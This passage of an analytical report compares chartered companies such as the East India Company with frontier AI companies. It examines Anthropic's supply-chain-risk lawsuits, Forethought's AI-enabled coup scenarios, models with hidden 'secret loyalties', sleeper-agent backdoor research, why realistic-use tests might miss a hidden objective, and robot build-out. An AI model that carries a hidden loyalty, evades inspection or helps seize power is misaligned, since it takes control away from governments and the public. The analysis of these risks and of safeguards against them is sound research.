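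Two years later Rhodes turned to the Transvaal, an independent republic of Dutch-speaking settlers with the world's richest goldfields. He and other mine owners planned a rising by foreign workers in Johannesburg and smuggled in rifles for them. Leander Starr Jameson, who ran the conquered Ndebele territory for the company, waited on the border with about 600 men, most of them company police. The rising was repeatedly postponed, but Jameson invaded anyway on 29 December 1895. Britain's high commissioner sent messengers ordering him back, but he ignored them. His men had failed to cut the telegraph line to the Transvaal's capital, so the government knew he was coming. Johannesburg did not rise in time to help him. Transvaal forces surrounded his column, and he surrendered on 2 January 1896.

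The Transvaal was small, but its citizens had rifles and were united against the invasion. Like Zemurray and Mir Jafar's backers, Jameson had counted on allies inside the country, but his allies were not ready.

Britain's response shows what a chartered company could expect when it embarrassed its home state. Joseph Chamberlain, the minister for the colonies, condemned the raid, though he had given the company the strip of land from which Jameson set out earlier that autumn. A parliamentary inquiry cleared him of involvement, but historians still argue about how much he knew. Rhodes resigned as prime minister of the Cape. A London court sentenced Jameson to 15 months in prison, but he was released within six months because of ill health and became prime minister of the Cape in 1904.

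The company suffered more from the loss of its police. In March 1896, while many of the police were in custody, the Ndebele rebelled, and the settlers needed British troops to save them. The British government then put the company's armed men under a Crown officer. It let the company go on governing until the 1920s, and shareholders received no dividend in that time.

### Why historians think such companies rose and fell

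Phillips and Sharman attribute the rise of chartered companies mainly to abilities that states lacked. Around 1600, European governments were too poor and badly organised to fight or rule across an ocean. A company could raise money from investors for decades at a time and spread its military costs over all its voyages. Its managers gave agents abroad a personal stake in success, for instance by letting them trade on their own account. Portugal, which ran its Asian trade through royal officials, lost much of it to the Dutch company. The French and Danish kings chartered companies too, but would not give up control of them, and investors stayed away.

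On this account, the companies lost their advantage and fell because ruling large populations and fighting bigger wars cost more than trade could cover, while European states became able to run empires themselves. Late nineteenth-century attempts to revive the form, including Rhodes's, mostly lost money. The publisher's summary of *Outsourcing Empire*, Phillips and Sharman's book on the subject, adds that people had come to see public and private business as separate, so the companies lost legitimacy as well as usefulness.

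The historian Philip Stern argues in *The Company-State* that the East India Company was a kind of government from early on, well before it conquered Bengal, rather than a business that strayed into politics. He disagrees with Adam Smith, who called it a "strange absurdity" for merchants to be sovereigns, because towns, guilds and universities all governed people in the seventeenth century. Peers (2012), reviewing the book, describes how the company minted coins, gave Madras a mayor and twelve aldermen in 1687, and ruled on who could carry an umbrella there. Phillips and Sharman draw on Stern's research but call the company a hybrid of state and firm. According to New Books Network, Stern does not accept that description.

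Stern also dates the start of the company's decline earlier. After the revolution of 1688, Parliament claimed more power over English subjects everywhere, and the company lost some independence because it needed the navy's help against pirates and rivals. Raianu (2025) summarises Stern's account as ending with a centralising national state seizing "the reins of empire" in the early nineteenth century. Ideas about what a company was for changed over the same period.

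Thomson puts more weight on pressure from other countries. Rulers licensed private violence because it brought them wealth and power they could not get from their own parliaments and treasuries. It also let them deny responsibility when something went wrong. Other governments eventually stopped accepting that excuse. British diplomats negotiating with France and the Netherlands found it awkward that nobody could say who was sovereign in India, and in 1813 and 1814 Britain settled the matter in its own law and in treaties. The Hudson's Bay Company, which ruled much of what is now Canada, gave up its powers in 1870 largely because Britain feared that the United States would take the land.

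Foreign pressure explains the Canadian case and the timing of Britain's claim to sovereignty in India well. It does not explain the changes of 1773, 1784 and 1858 well, which Thomson's own narrative traces to an empty treasury, a struggle in Parliament and a revolt. Atherton, in *The Company and the State, Part I*, reports the political scientist Swati Srivastava's related argument, which gives states a stronger motive of their own because they came to see the company as a rival sovereign that they could not leave unchecked. That would support Thompson's prediction about AI companies, but Britain took 85 years, from 1773 to 1858, to bring the East India Company fully under control.

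Money seems to have mattered most in the cases with the best evidence. Both East India companies asked their governments for help when war and administration had used up their revenue, and each government asked for control in return. But Phillips and Sharman's account does not explain why Britain left the East India Company in place for decades after it could have ruled India directly. Stern's point that many people in Britain did not yet find a governing company strange helps explain the delay.

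### Does the comparison fit AI companies?

The East India Company got its right to fight from the British state. A frontier AI company has no charter to make war, and in many American states it would break the law by drilling its guards as soldiers. The comparison would be much closer if a government gave such a company armed work.

The company also made its conquests far from home, against weak or divided rulers. It lost to the Mughal Empire when the empire was strong, and won Bengal after central authority had broken down and a general was willing to change sides. No frontier AI company has a home government that weak or divided. A company might find such a government abroad, as Zemurray did in Honduras, but it would still need its own government to allow the venture or ignore it.

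No chartered company tried to seize power in its home country. The companies' clashes with their home governments were small. In 1741 the Hudson's Bay Company's men fired across the bows of two Royal Navy ships that had come to spend the winter at their fort, and then let the crews stay. The East India Company's quarrel over Pondichéry was more serious, but the company was only trying to gain control of the town.

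This record is only partly reassuring, because distance explains much of it. The East India Company's regiments could not march on Parliament from Bengal. An AI company that acquired a force would probably keep it near its offices and data centres, in the same country as the government. The East India Company's other restraints would still apply, since an AI company's leaders also live within reach of the police and its property depends on the courts.

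The strongest support for Amodei's comparison is how gradually the company changed. Its army eventually reached a quarter of a million men, which no one had planned in 1662. The company hired guards because of thieves, soldiers because of the French, and more soldiers to protect the territory the first ones had won, and each decision was easy to defend. Parliament did not pass its first serious law on the company's government of India until eight years after the company began collecting Bengal's taxes, and did not create the Board of Control until eleven years after that.

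An AI company could take a similar series of reasonable steps, beginning with armed guards carrying rifles at a remote data centre. But the East India Company's army grew very rapidly only once its soldiers brought in more money than they cost, or seemed to. Data centre guards are an expense, so a company has good reason to keep their number down. A government that wanted an early warning might therefore look for a private force that earns revenue, for example by protecting other people's property or collecting money they owe.

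The company also lobbied, as AI companies do. It helped to defeat Fox's bill, and its officers stopped an army reform that ministers wanted. Governments are coming to depend on AI companies for tax revenue and investment, as Britain depended on the company's customs duties. AI companies may not need to delay oversight for as long to benefit. The Board of Control came 19 years after the company was granted Bengal's taxes, whereas Amodei notes in the same essay that AI models went in four years from hardly being able to program to doing most of the programming at the leading AI companies.

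It is more doubtful that the company ever captured the British state, as Amodei's wording suggests it did. It bought influence there, but lost most of its major disputes with the government once it needed a loan. The phrase better describes the Dutch company, whose directors held public office, and Rhodes, who ran a colony and an armed company at the same time. An AI executive who took a senior government post without giving up the company would have a similar dual role.

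Parliament also had scheduled opportunities to change the company's terms, which legislatures lack with AI companies. From 1793 the company's charter ran for twenty years at a time, so the directors had to ask for a new one in 1813 and 1833, and Parliament could set new terms. An American corporation normally has no expiry date, so a government that wants to change its terms has to choose when to do so and start the debate itself.

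## Can a company gain command of force by working for the state?

No government has given a frontier AI company the East India Company's right to raise troops, but the US military now uses AI companies' models in its daily work. A company might therefore gain power over a state's existing soldiers and weapons without raising its own troops.

How much power a company gains depends on what it does for the armed forces. It may supply them with products, as a tyre maker does, or advise them, though officers can ignore its advice. It can block force if it can stop a unit or a weapon from working, as SpaceX did to Ukrainian drones in 2022. It commands force only if armed people or machines carry out its orders. Suppose a general tells an armed drone to return to base while the manufacturer tells it to attack. If the drone returns, the manufacturer does not command it, even if the company wrote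 the drone's software and could have grounded it.

### What AI companies do for the military now

Most of the companies' military work consists of supplying products and services. In July 2025 the Pentagon signed agreements worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, Musk's AI company, which has since merged with SpaceX. That December it opened GenAI.mil, a website that offers chatbots to about three million military and civilian staff, starting with Google's Gemini. Staff use it for office work such as drafting reports and searching documents, so a fault would inconvenience them but would not stop a battle.

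Other models are used closer to the fighting. Fox News reported that during the 2026 war with Iran, the US military confirmed it was using "advanced AI tools" and said that humans make the final decisions. Formally the tools only advise, but the difference between advising and deciding can become small when officers are in a hurry. The Israeli magazine +972 reported in April 2024 that officers in Gaza had sometimes spent about 20 seconds approving a target suggested by a system called Lavender. Israel's military replied that the system was only a database for analysts to consult. Even if the magazine was right, the officers were still free to refuse, and the system served the army's purposes, not those of an outside company.

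Some technology executives have gone further and joined the army. In June 2025 the US Army Reserve commissioned four of them as lieutenant colonels in a new unit, Detachment 201. They were Andrew Bosworth of Meta, Kevin Weil of OpenAI, Shyam Sankar of Palantir, which makes data software for armies and spies, and Bob McGrew, a former head of research at OpenAI. The four advise the army part-time and lead no troops, although a lieutenant colonel often commands a battalion and a few battalions have been enough for some coups. While on duty, they must follow a general's orders and are subject to military law.

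OpenAI may have more power to block the use of force than Anthropic ever did. When it agreed in February 2026 to put its models on classified systems, OpenAI wrote that they would run in the cloud, with its own safety software around them and its own cleared staff involved. If that is accurate, OpenAI has people and software in place while the military uses the models. Amodei dismissed these safeguards as "safety theater" in a leaked memo to his staff, but his company is OpenAI's closest rival and had just lost the contract.

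Hacking is the one area where politicians have proposed giving companies something closer to command. A company with a government licence to attack criminals' computers would choose the method and direct its own staff or models. Tom Graves, a Republican congressman, introduced bills in 2017 and 2019 that would have protected companies from prosecution for some kinds of hacking back, but neither became law. In August 2025 another Republican, David Schweikert, proposed letting the president issue letters of marque against foreign cybercriminals. His bill went to a House committee. Governments once gave such letters to privateers, private ships that captured enemy vessels for profit, but Congress has not issued one since the War of 1812. With such a letter, an AI company could earn money by attacking other people's networks, much as the East India Company's soldiers came to pay for themselves.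 The letter would cover only foreign targets, though, and the government could withdraw it.

### Could Anthropic have switched Claude off?

The best public evidence about vendor control over a frontier model comes from the two lawsuits over Anthropic's designation as a supply chain risk. Emil Michael, the official who negotiated with the company and wrote the memo justifying the designation, warned that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour "in the middle of ongoing warfighting operations". Hegseth likewise described a power to block when he accused the company, in a post quoted by Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026), of seeking a "veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military".

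In *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War* (2026), Judge Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found no evidence that Anthropic could control a model already in use. Her ruling relies mainly on the account of Thiyagu Ramasamy, who runs Anthropic's government business. He has an obvious interest in the answer, but the government did not rebut him. Once Anthropic hands a finished model to the department or one of its main contractors, it cannot "access, alter, or shut down" the model or see what soldiers type into it. Claude Gov, the version for national security users, gives each request a risk score, but Anthropic can't read the scores and the scoring software can't intervene. The company's ban on autonomous warfare was therefore only a contract term, and Anthropic would probably not have known if officers had broken it.

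To change Claude, Anthropic has to train a replacement model, because it cannot patch the existing one. Before using the new model, the department and its cloud suppliers test it with requests that imitate real work and compare its answers with those of other models and of people. Anthropic does not run or supervise these tests. According to Axios' *Anthropic* (2026), the company made much the same case to the appeals court in Washington, telling the judges that it had no kill switch and that the Pentagon could test its models first.

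The government changed its argument as this evidence came in. On 17 March 2026 Michael told Lin's court that Anthropic's leaders were "reasonably likely" to alter Claude or shut it off before or during an operation. A week later he filed a second statement that discussed only the danger from new versions. The government's lawyers then wrote that the department feared a poisoned update, and that real-time access was not its "true concern". Lin was not persuaded, because many suppliers of military software could hide something in an update. She found Anthropic unusual only in that it had asked questions and argued in public.

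Michael said that at a meeting in December 2025, Anthropic's leaders told officials to call the company in real time if they needed an exception to one of its two limits. If his account is accurate, it would worry commanders, because a soldier under missile attack can't wait for a company to answer the phone. But the offer was for exceptions to a contract, and Claude Gov would have kept running whether or not anyone called. Lin found no evidence that the company had sought any control over operations beyond the limits.

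The judges in Washington cared less about the kill switch. Axios reported that at the May hearing, Judge Katsas set aside the question of a kill switch "in real time", because the department would still have a model it could not predict. The government's lawyer added that Anthropic might draw new red lines later. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes the majority's eventual reasoning that Anthropic shapes Claude's behaviour by training each new version, and that the department "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber". An army needs new models to keep up with its enemies, and Anthropic decides what those models will refuse to do.

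The D.C. Circuit also had specific facts to consider beyond a theoretical risk. Anthropic trains Claude to follow a written constitution of values, and has stopped it from helping to make biological, chemical, nuclear or radiological weapons. An Anthropic executive had asked a contractor about Claude's use in a sensitive operation abroad. According to press reports described in Bot Mutiny, the contractor was Palantir and the operation was the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in January 2026. Michael wrote that the question made officials doubt whether the software would keep working. Katsas concluded that the department "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" (quoted in Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*).

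The two courts applied different definitions of a supply chain risk, so they disagree less about the technology than their results suggest. Katsas's majority wrote that it had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under the narrower law she applied. The courts did not find that Anthropic could interfere with a running model, though neither doubted that the company shapes the next one.

Anthropic could therefore block the use of Claude, but much more slowly than SpaceX could block Ukraine's terminals. Nobody in either case alleged that Anthropic could have used Claude to give orders to the armed forces, although a poisoned update would be one way to try.

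### How supplying machines could become commanding them

A hidden change to a model would matter far more if the model controlled weapons. Forethought starts from this point in its April 2025 report on AI-enabled coups and argues that a very small group, perhaps one person, could seize power even in an established democracy.

The argument starts from a limit Amodei also described, that rulers need people to carry out their orders and those people can refuse. AI that could do the work of soldiers and officials would remove that limit. Armed forces may be cautious about replacing soldiers with machines, but they will be under pressure to follow quickly if a rival country's army automates first. Once machines do most of the fighting, a plotter no longer has to convince officers that he will win. His success depends instead on whom the machines obey, and somebody has to settle that when the machines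 are built.

A state's use of military robots could go wrong openly, through a badly designed chain of command. In one of Forethought's scenarios, a country in a tense standoff with a rival buys robots to replace its soldiers. The head of state insists that the robots obey him as commander-in-chief, and everyone is in a hurry. The makers train the robots to follow both the law and the head of state, but nobody settles which takes priority when they conflict. Some of the robots later carry out an illegal order. This route favours presidents and generals. A company leader would gain from it only if the design also gave the supplier some authority, for example over maintenance or emergencies.

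Secret loyalty, a hidden disposition to serve someone other than the apparent owner, would favour the company. Forethought thinks that leaders of AI projects are the people most likely to create it, especially if AI has already replaced the engineers who might object. A chief executive could tell the company's AI workers to make the next generation of models loyal to him, and those models could make their successors loyal to him too. If the armed forces eventually bought one of those successors, they might test it and give it weapons without knowing whom it served.

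The D.C. Circuit's point about training concerns the same channel. If a supplier shapes each new version, the customer has to trust the supplier again with every purchase. But the restrictions that worried the judges were public and made Claude do less. A secret loyalty would have to stay hidden for years, through several generations of models and other people's tests, and then make the machines act together at the right moment. That is much harder than producing a refusal, and Forethought's argument depends on AI capable enough to do it.

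### What the argument assumes

Forethought says its scenarios need AI far beyond that of 2025. They require systems that are better than the best human experts at designing weapons, planning strategy and hacking, and robots that can fully replace soldiers. Forethought reported that many researchers and industry leaders thought AI could plausibly surpass human experts within five to ten years. The two kinds of loyalty also require armed forces and governments to use such systems widely. A coup would be more likely if one company were ahead of the rest, but the argument does not depend on this. It also does not depend on solving the problem of making AI do what its makers intend, because a plotter might use machines that only appeared to obey him and then lose power to them.

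AI has moved quickly towards the first condition since the report came out, at least in programming and hacking, but armies are much further from the second. Some weapons have chosen their own targets for decades. The US Navy has used the Phalanx, a gun that can fire at incoming missiles by itself, since 1980, and Israel's Harpy drone circles an area until it detects a radar and then dives into it. In Ukraine, some drones steer themselves over the last few hundred metres, so they can still hit the target if the pilot's signal is jammed, but a person has usually picked that target. In 2023 the Pentagon promised to field thousands of autonomous systems within two years, but by most accounts it had delivered hundreds by the deadline.

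None of these machines could carry out a coup. A Phalanx can destroy a missile but cannot arrest a minister, guard a television station or tell a loyal colonel from a disloyal one. Each drone needs a crew to launch and repair it, and the crew can refuse. Since 2012, American policy has required commanders and operators to keep "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, but the policy bans very little, and a defence secretary could rewrite it without Congress's approval.

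An army would probably be partly automated for a long time, and the people left in it would still matter. But a plotter would not have to wait for full automation. An army with a few thousand capable robots and a million people might be at risk if the robots were stationed near the capital and the people were unsure what to do.

### Buying from several companies

Armies could buy their machines from several companies so that no single supplier would control them all. Whether this works depends on how much of an army a plotter needs. Suppose, for illustration, that any supplier has a 5 percent chance of having hidden a loyalty in its machines. An army that buys everything from one company runs a 5 percent risk. If it divides its purchases equally among three companies, and a coup needs at least two thirds of the machines, the risk falls to about 0.7 percent. But if one third of the machines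 would be enough, the risk rises to about 14 percent, because a single compromised supplier would be sufficient.

Using more suppliers therefore helps only if the loyal robots would fight the disloyal ones, or if people could stop them. The example also assumes that the three companies are independent. If all three built their robots on the same underlying model, one hidden loyalty would compromise the whole army. The same would be true if each company used a rival's AI to write its training code. A government signing three separate contracts could easily overlook such a connection.

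### Testing for hidden loyalties

Researchers have shown that models can have hidden behaviour and that people can sometimes find it. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic trained models to write sound code when told that the year was 2023 and code with security flaws when told that it was 2024. Standard safety training did not remove this behaviour. The experiment provides little evidence about loyalty to a person, because the researchers put in a simple trigger and knew what it was. But it shows that a model can behave well in tests and still have a hidden flaw.

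A later experiment was more encouraging. In 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues, also at Anthropic, trained a model with a hidden objective and asked four teams to identify it. Three succeeded. The fourth team, which could only exchange messages with the model and had no access to its inner workings or training data, failed.

The tests that Lin described, in which the Pentagon judges a new Claude by its answers to realistic requests, are a good way to find out whether a model is useful and fairly predictable. But if the supplier were deliberately hiding something, the tests would look more like the method of the team that failed. Governments could ask for much better access, including training records and the right to question engineers. Forethought warns that even then, a secret loyalty could be very difficult to find if the company's technology was well ahead of the inspectors'.

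The company's own staff may be a better protection for now. Hundreds of people work on a frontier model, and some would object to a hidden loyalty or tell the police. When the government tried to exclude Anthropic, employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief in the D.C. Circuit supporting their employers' competitor. Backing a rival in court takes less courage than exposing a plot, but it suggests that these employees do not simply follow their companies' interests. The protection weakens as AI takes over the staff's work, and it could disappear without anyone deciding to remove it.

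### Why a state should fear its own guards

Rulers have long known that whoever protects them can also overthrow them. Political scientists call this the guardianship dilemma. An army too weak to overthrow a ruler may also be too weak to defend him. Rulers have responded by dividing their forces. Saudi Arabia, for instance, keeps a National Guard separate from its army, partly to protect the royal family. A government that guards against its own generals has even more reason to stop a private company from commanding the robots it sells to the state. This is a strong objection to the idea that a company could gain command openly.

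In *The Guardianship Dilemma* (2015), Blake McMahon and Branislav Slantchev argued that the danger of a coup by a ruler's armed servants is smaller than it looks when the country has a powerful foreign enemy. A servant who overthrows the ruler must then face the same enemy with the country in chaos. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a company controls a state's robots. Staying loyal is worth 30 points to the company's leader, ruling the country is worth 100, and a coup has a 50 percent chance of success and leaves him with nothing if it fails. With no foreign enemy, a coup is worth 50 points on average, which is more than loyalty. Now suppose an enemy would conquer the country half the time after a coup, but only a tenth of the time if the country stayed united, and that conquest would also leave him with nothing. A coup is then worth 25 points and loyalty 27, so he does better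 by staying loyal.

In this model, a government racing against a dangerous rival can arm its servants more safely than one at peace. McMahon and Slantchev found that the risk of a coup arises when the ruler and the armed servant disagree about how dangerous the enemy is. An AI company might well know more about this than its government, because it knows what its unreleased models can do. If its leader privately believed that those models would hold off the enemy four times out of five even after a coup, the coup would be worth 40 points to him, and loyalty at most 30. Officials who thought the foreign threat was keeping him loyal would have no way of knowing they were wrong.

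The dilemma also assumes that rulers know whom they are arming. A government will watch a general because he has troops. If a company's machines were secretly loyal to it, the government would believe that it commanded them, and so would have no particular reason to guard against the company. A ruler's natural suspicion therefore matters less than testing and inspection, unless it leads him to pay for them.

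### If a company leader and a president work together

A company leader might cooperate with a head of state who wants to stay in power illegally. The head of state would bring the legal authority over the armed forces that the company lacks, and the company would bring machines that don't refuse orders. Together they would be more dangerous than either alone, though one would soon have more power than the other.

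At first the president would have more power than the company. Soldiers and police already obey him, so he could have a company leader who displeased him jailed the same day. Judges also tend to defer to him on defence. When the D.C. Circuit ruled against Anthropic, the majority wrote that "it is the President and the Secretary of War" who must balance the risks of military AI (Stanciuc, 2026, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*).

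The German steel magnate Fritz Thyssen helped finance Hitler's rise, but his money gave him no command over the Nazis' men and did not protect him when he opposed the regime. He objected to the persecution of Jews and to the war, and fled the country in 1939. The regime confiscated his property. French police arrested him after France fell and handed him over to Germany, where he spent most of the rest of the war in detention, including in concentration camps.

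Someone who already commands the ruler's forces is in a far better position. In the eighth century the Frankish kings reigned while a chief minister, the mayor of the palace, led the army. In 751 the mayor, Pippin, deposed the king, who came from a very old dynasty but had no soldiers who would fight for him. Pippin then took the throne himself, with the pope's approval.

Whether an AI executive ended up like Thyssen or Pippin would depend on whom the machines obeyed. If they obeyed the president, he would no longer need the executive once he had the machines and someone else to maintain them. Forethought expects that a successful coup leader could replace even his closest allies with AI. If the machines secretly obeyed the executive, he could remove the president at any time. Each partner would know this, so each would want control over the training, and a sensible president would send his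 own engineers to check it. That mistrust gives everyone else some protection, because it might delay the plot or lead one partner to expose it. But it would not help much if the president didn't understand the technology, or if each man thought he could remove the other later.

The executive also has less to gain from such a plot than the president. He is already rich and free, and success would leave him at the mercy of a partner who had just shown he did not respect the law. A president facing prison or likely to lose an election has more reason to take the risk. The more likely danger is therefore that a president uses a company to get command of an automated army, with the company's leader as a willing or frightened helper.

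### Safeguards

Forethought recommends that governments buy military AI from several providers and ensure that no single person can direct enough of it to stage a coup. It also wants companies to check their models for secret loyalties, give outsiders access to their best systems, and maintain security that works even against their own senior executives. A head of state might try to remove these protections on the way to power. Forethought replies that one person cannot cancel some of them, such as oversight by a legislature, and that leaders may never seriously consider a coup if no easy opportunity appears.

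In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei similarly worried that too few people would have their "fingers on the button" of a drone army, and suggested that branches of government other than the executive might need to oversee such weapons directly. Control could be divided by having one agency hold the weapons and another the codes that activate them, or by requiring approval for large operations from officers who do not report to one another. Each extra approval slows the army down, so these rules suit operations inside a country better than defence against missiles.

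Training models to refuse illegal orders would protect against both executives and presidents, but it may conflict with the D.C. Circuit's ruling, under which even well-meant restrictions can make a supplier a supply chain risk. Refusing only to help with a coup should not make a supplier a risk, because the department asked for lawful uses and a coup is not one. But in a real crisis, a president would insist that his orders were lawful, and the model or its maker would have to judge whether he was right. Congress could help by specifying in advance what military AI must refuse.

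Existing oversight mostly applies to the companies. On 29 September 2026 AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments, with President Trump. Reuters reported in December that six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. Good auditors might find a model that was secretly loyal to a chief executive. But none of the commitments Reuters described limits what a president may do with the models, so they offer little protection against a president who plans to misuse them.

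Courts could check the president as well as the companies if judges had an off switch for military machines used at home. The judges Hamilton described had to rely on the executive to enforce their rulings, but judges with a switch could stop an illegal operation directly. The switch would have to require several judges in different places, since one judge might be corrupt, frightened or wrong. A foreign enemy that stole the codes could disarm the country, so armed forces would resist having the switch on anything that defends the border. Machines secretly built to obey someone else might also keep operating unless the switch physically cut their power or the signals they needed.

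A ban on fully autonomous weapons inside the country would be simpler. Armies could still use them abroad, where the case for speed is strongest. American law already distinguishes to some extent between using the military at home and abroad. The Posse Comitatus Act of 1878 generally forbids the use of federal troops to enforce the law at home, though Congress has allowed exceptions, including for insurrections. A violation would be hard to conceal, because people would notice armed robots in a city more easily than a hidden flaw in a model. The ban would not stop a president who had already decided to break the law, and the military could bring home machines built for a foreign war. But if the ban kept such weapons out of domestic bases and police forces, a president who wanted to clear a parliament building would still have to send people, as Yoon did in Seoul, and some of them might deliberately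 delay.

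## Could robots and drones give a company a force of its own?

A company that couldn't get hidden control of an army's robots might build its own. Robots that work as designed wouldn't desert, demand more pay or talk to the police, as guards and mercenaries might. Much of the work of building them would also be legal. An American company may build as many humanoid robots and civilian drones as it likes, although federal law forbids it to fly armed drones without permission.

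### The build-out scenarios

One of Forethought's routes to a coup does not require the state to automate its armed forces first. In this scenario, a company's AI takes over the company's AI research and speeds it up, then learns other office work and physical work. The company replaces all its employees, invents years' worth of technology in months and earns trillions of dollars, which it spends on factories and general-purpose robots. When the government tries to break it up as a monopoly, the chief executive has the robots build an army of tiny drones. The drones disable military and government leaders and patrol the capital, and the chief executive declares himself head of state.

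Forethought offers this as an illustration, and nothing like it has happened. Each step assumes something that may turn out to be false.

| Step | What has to be true |
|---|---|
| AI takes over AI research | Progress speeds up sharply, even though experiments need time and chips |
| One company pulls ahead | Rivals don't catch up, and the company keeps its best models to itself |
| AI designs new weapons | The designs work without years of physical testing |
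| Robots run the factories | Robots can mine, build and repair with almost no people |
| The company switches to making weapons | The switch is fast, and officials don't notice in time |
| The company uses the weapons | It wins before the army responds, and can then hold the country |

If each of the six assumptions independently had an 80 percent chance of holding, the whole story would have about a 26 percent chance of coming true. At 50 percent each, the chance would be under 2 percent. Multiplying the chances this way understates the story's likelihood because the assumptions aren't independent. AI that could design weapons would probably also be good at running factories.

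MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, also think that a company at the technological frontier could build an automated army from scratch, perhaps very quickly. Their agreement adds little independent support, since Forethought's report thanks both men for their comments. But they add an economic argument. Until now, machines have needed people to work them, so a shortage of people has limited how fast industry could grow. Robots that could do nearly all manual work could build more robots, along with the mines, power stations and factories needed to make still more. MacAskill and Moorhouse call this an industrial explosion. They expect it to begin fairly gradually, because people would have to help build the first capable robots.

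*A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025), a collection of stories about how AI might lead to the death of nearly everyone, includes one in which a company ends up fighting its own government without anyone planning a coup. Robotics companies become able to mine and manufacture everything they need to make more robots. Governments feel threatened, but politicians split along party lines over how to respond, and most legislatures pass nothing. Employees come to see their company's robots as better protection than the state. Those who dislike this resign, which leaves a staff more loyal to the company. Then one company shoots down foreign spy drones over its site and strikes back abroad without permission. Its own government sends the police, its executives answer with a cyberattack, and the government responds with military force. Fighting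 breaks out between companies and governments around the world.

Critch and Tsimerman's scenario resembles the East India Company's history more than Forethought's does, because the company arms itself in small steps that each look defensive. Its dates are less convincing, with humanoid robots doing almost any human job by 2027 and self-sustaining fleets by 2029.

### The robots of 2026

Manufacturers shipped more than 16,000 humanoid robots worldwide between July and September 2026, bringing the year's total to more than 38,000. Modern Robotics' *China's humanoid robot makers explained* (2026) reports these figures from the research firm Counterpoint, and that five Chinese companies accounted for 85 percent of the quarter's shipments. The world total for all of 2025 was about 13,000, according to TechNode's *China's AgiBot leads global humanoid robot shipments in 2025, Omdia says* (2026).

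The largest maker of humanoid robots, AgiBot of Shanghai, shipped 9,700 in the first half of 2026, according to Counterpoint Research's *Global humanoid robot shipments soar nearly 300 percent YoY in H1 2026*. Yang (2026), in the Chinese news site DoNews, gives Counterpoint's numbers for the next few makers: over 7,000 for Unitree, over 1,100 for Galbot, about 1,000 for UBTech and 650 for Leju. The American makers Figure AI, Agility Robotics and Tesla each shipped between 150 and 500 in 2025, according to Eurasia Magazine's *Chinese firms lead global humanoid robot production in 2025*.

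Few of these robots do useful work. Counterpoint found that over 60 percent of those shipped in the first half of the year went to entertainment, research and the collection of training data, and 13 percent to manufacturing. Tesla's Optimus shows the gap between making robots and using them. In August 2026 Tesla was making several hundred a week, roughly ten times its output that spring, according to a report by The Information summarised in *Tesla ramps Optimus to hundreds a week, but the robots can't generalize* (Lambert, 2026). Most stayed inside Tesla for tests and data collection. The ones in its factories did specific programmed tasks in supervised areas, and their hands were fragile. In October Musk postponed customer deliveries until late 2027, citing hands, durability and AI (Lambert, 2026, *Tesla pushes Optimus deliveries to late 2027, says hands still a problem*). MacAskill and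 Moorhouse, who expect rapid progress, compared the dexterity of general-purpose robots in 2025 to that of "an extremely drunk person".

Drones are far more numerous. The Chinese company DJI dominates the civilian market, and Ukraine's government said the country made more than two million drones in 2024. Most were small, cheap aircraft that a pilot flies into a target. They have made it very dangerous to move near the front, but Ukraine still needs infantry to hold ground.

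Ukraine also has the most experience with armed ground robots. Its army uses ground robots mainly to carry supplies forward and wounded soldiers back, and people steer them remotely. In December 2024 one Ukrainian brigade attacked Russian positions near Kharkiv using only drones and ground robots. In July 2025 another said that Russian soldiers had surrendered to its machines with no Ukrainian infantry present, which is the nearest thing yet to an arrest by robots. The same brigade reported that a robot with a machine gun had guarded a position for about six weeks, though its crew had to reload and service it every two days. These reports come from the units themselves, which had reason to publicise successes. Even if accurate, they describe small groups of machines that each had a human crew.

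### Which AI companies have robots?

The companies with the best AI models are mostly not the ones with the most robots. OpenAI invested in the robot makers 1X and Figure, though Figure ended their technical partnership in February 2025. Google owned Boston Dynamics from 2013 to 2017. It has since invested in Apptronik, a Texan maker of humanoid robots, and developed AI models for other companies' robots. In China, Alibaba and Tencent have both invested in Unitree. A minority investor can't order a robot maker to hand over its machines, and Chinese makers also answer to a government that has acted against defiant businessmen such as Jack Ma.

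Musk is the exception, because he runs both Tesla and SpaceX, which has AI models and satellites. On a call with investors in October 2025, he said that his main worry about his share of Tesla's votes was whether shareholders could oust him after he had built an "enormous robot army". He said that he would not be comfortable building it without "a strong influence" over it, though he did not ask for outright control. Tesla's shareholders approved a pay plan for him that November, although two firms that advise investors had recommended rejecting it. The plan could eventually raise his stake to about a quarter of the company, and one of its targets is delivering one million robots.

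In context, "robot army" most likely meant a very large number of robot workers, and Musk was arguing about shareholders rather than the government. His concern about who controls the robots was still reasonable, but his solution was to make himself harder to remove. That would be worse for the public, because a board that could dismiss the chief executive would be one of the few checks on someone with a million robots.

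### From 20,000 robots to a million

By September 2026 AgiBot had made 20,000 humanoid robots in total, according to Global Times' *Humanoid robot firms including AgiBot report rapid revenue growth* (2026). Reaching one million, 50 times as many, would take about 5.6 doublings, so the time needed depends on how quickly the total doubles.

AgiBot's total went from 5,000 to 10,000 robots in about 90 days, according to *AGIBOT Ranks #1 Global Humanoid Shipments 2025*, a page on the small trade site Robotics Press, and then took about six months to double again. MacAskill and Moorhouse work out doubling times for two hypothetical cases. In the first, a robot costs $100,000 and can replace a worker earning $50,000 a year. Because it works around the clock, it does about five times as much work, worth $250,000 a year, and costs perhaps $25,000 a year to run. It would pay for itself in under six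 months, so the owner could double the fleet in that time out of earnings alone. In the second, automated factories take two years to build copies of themselves, and three quarters of them are doing so at any time. The number of factories then doubles about every two and a half years.

| Time per doubling | Basis | Time from 20,000 to one million |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | AgiBot, December 2025 to March 2026 | 1.4 years |
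| 6 months | AgiBot, March to September 2026; MacAskill and Moorhouse's robot that pays for itself | 2.8 years |
| 1 year | Illustration | 5.6 years |
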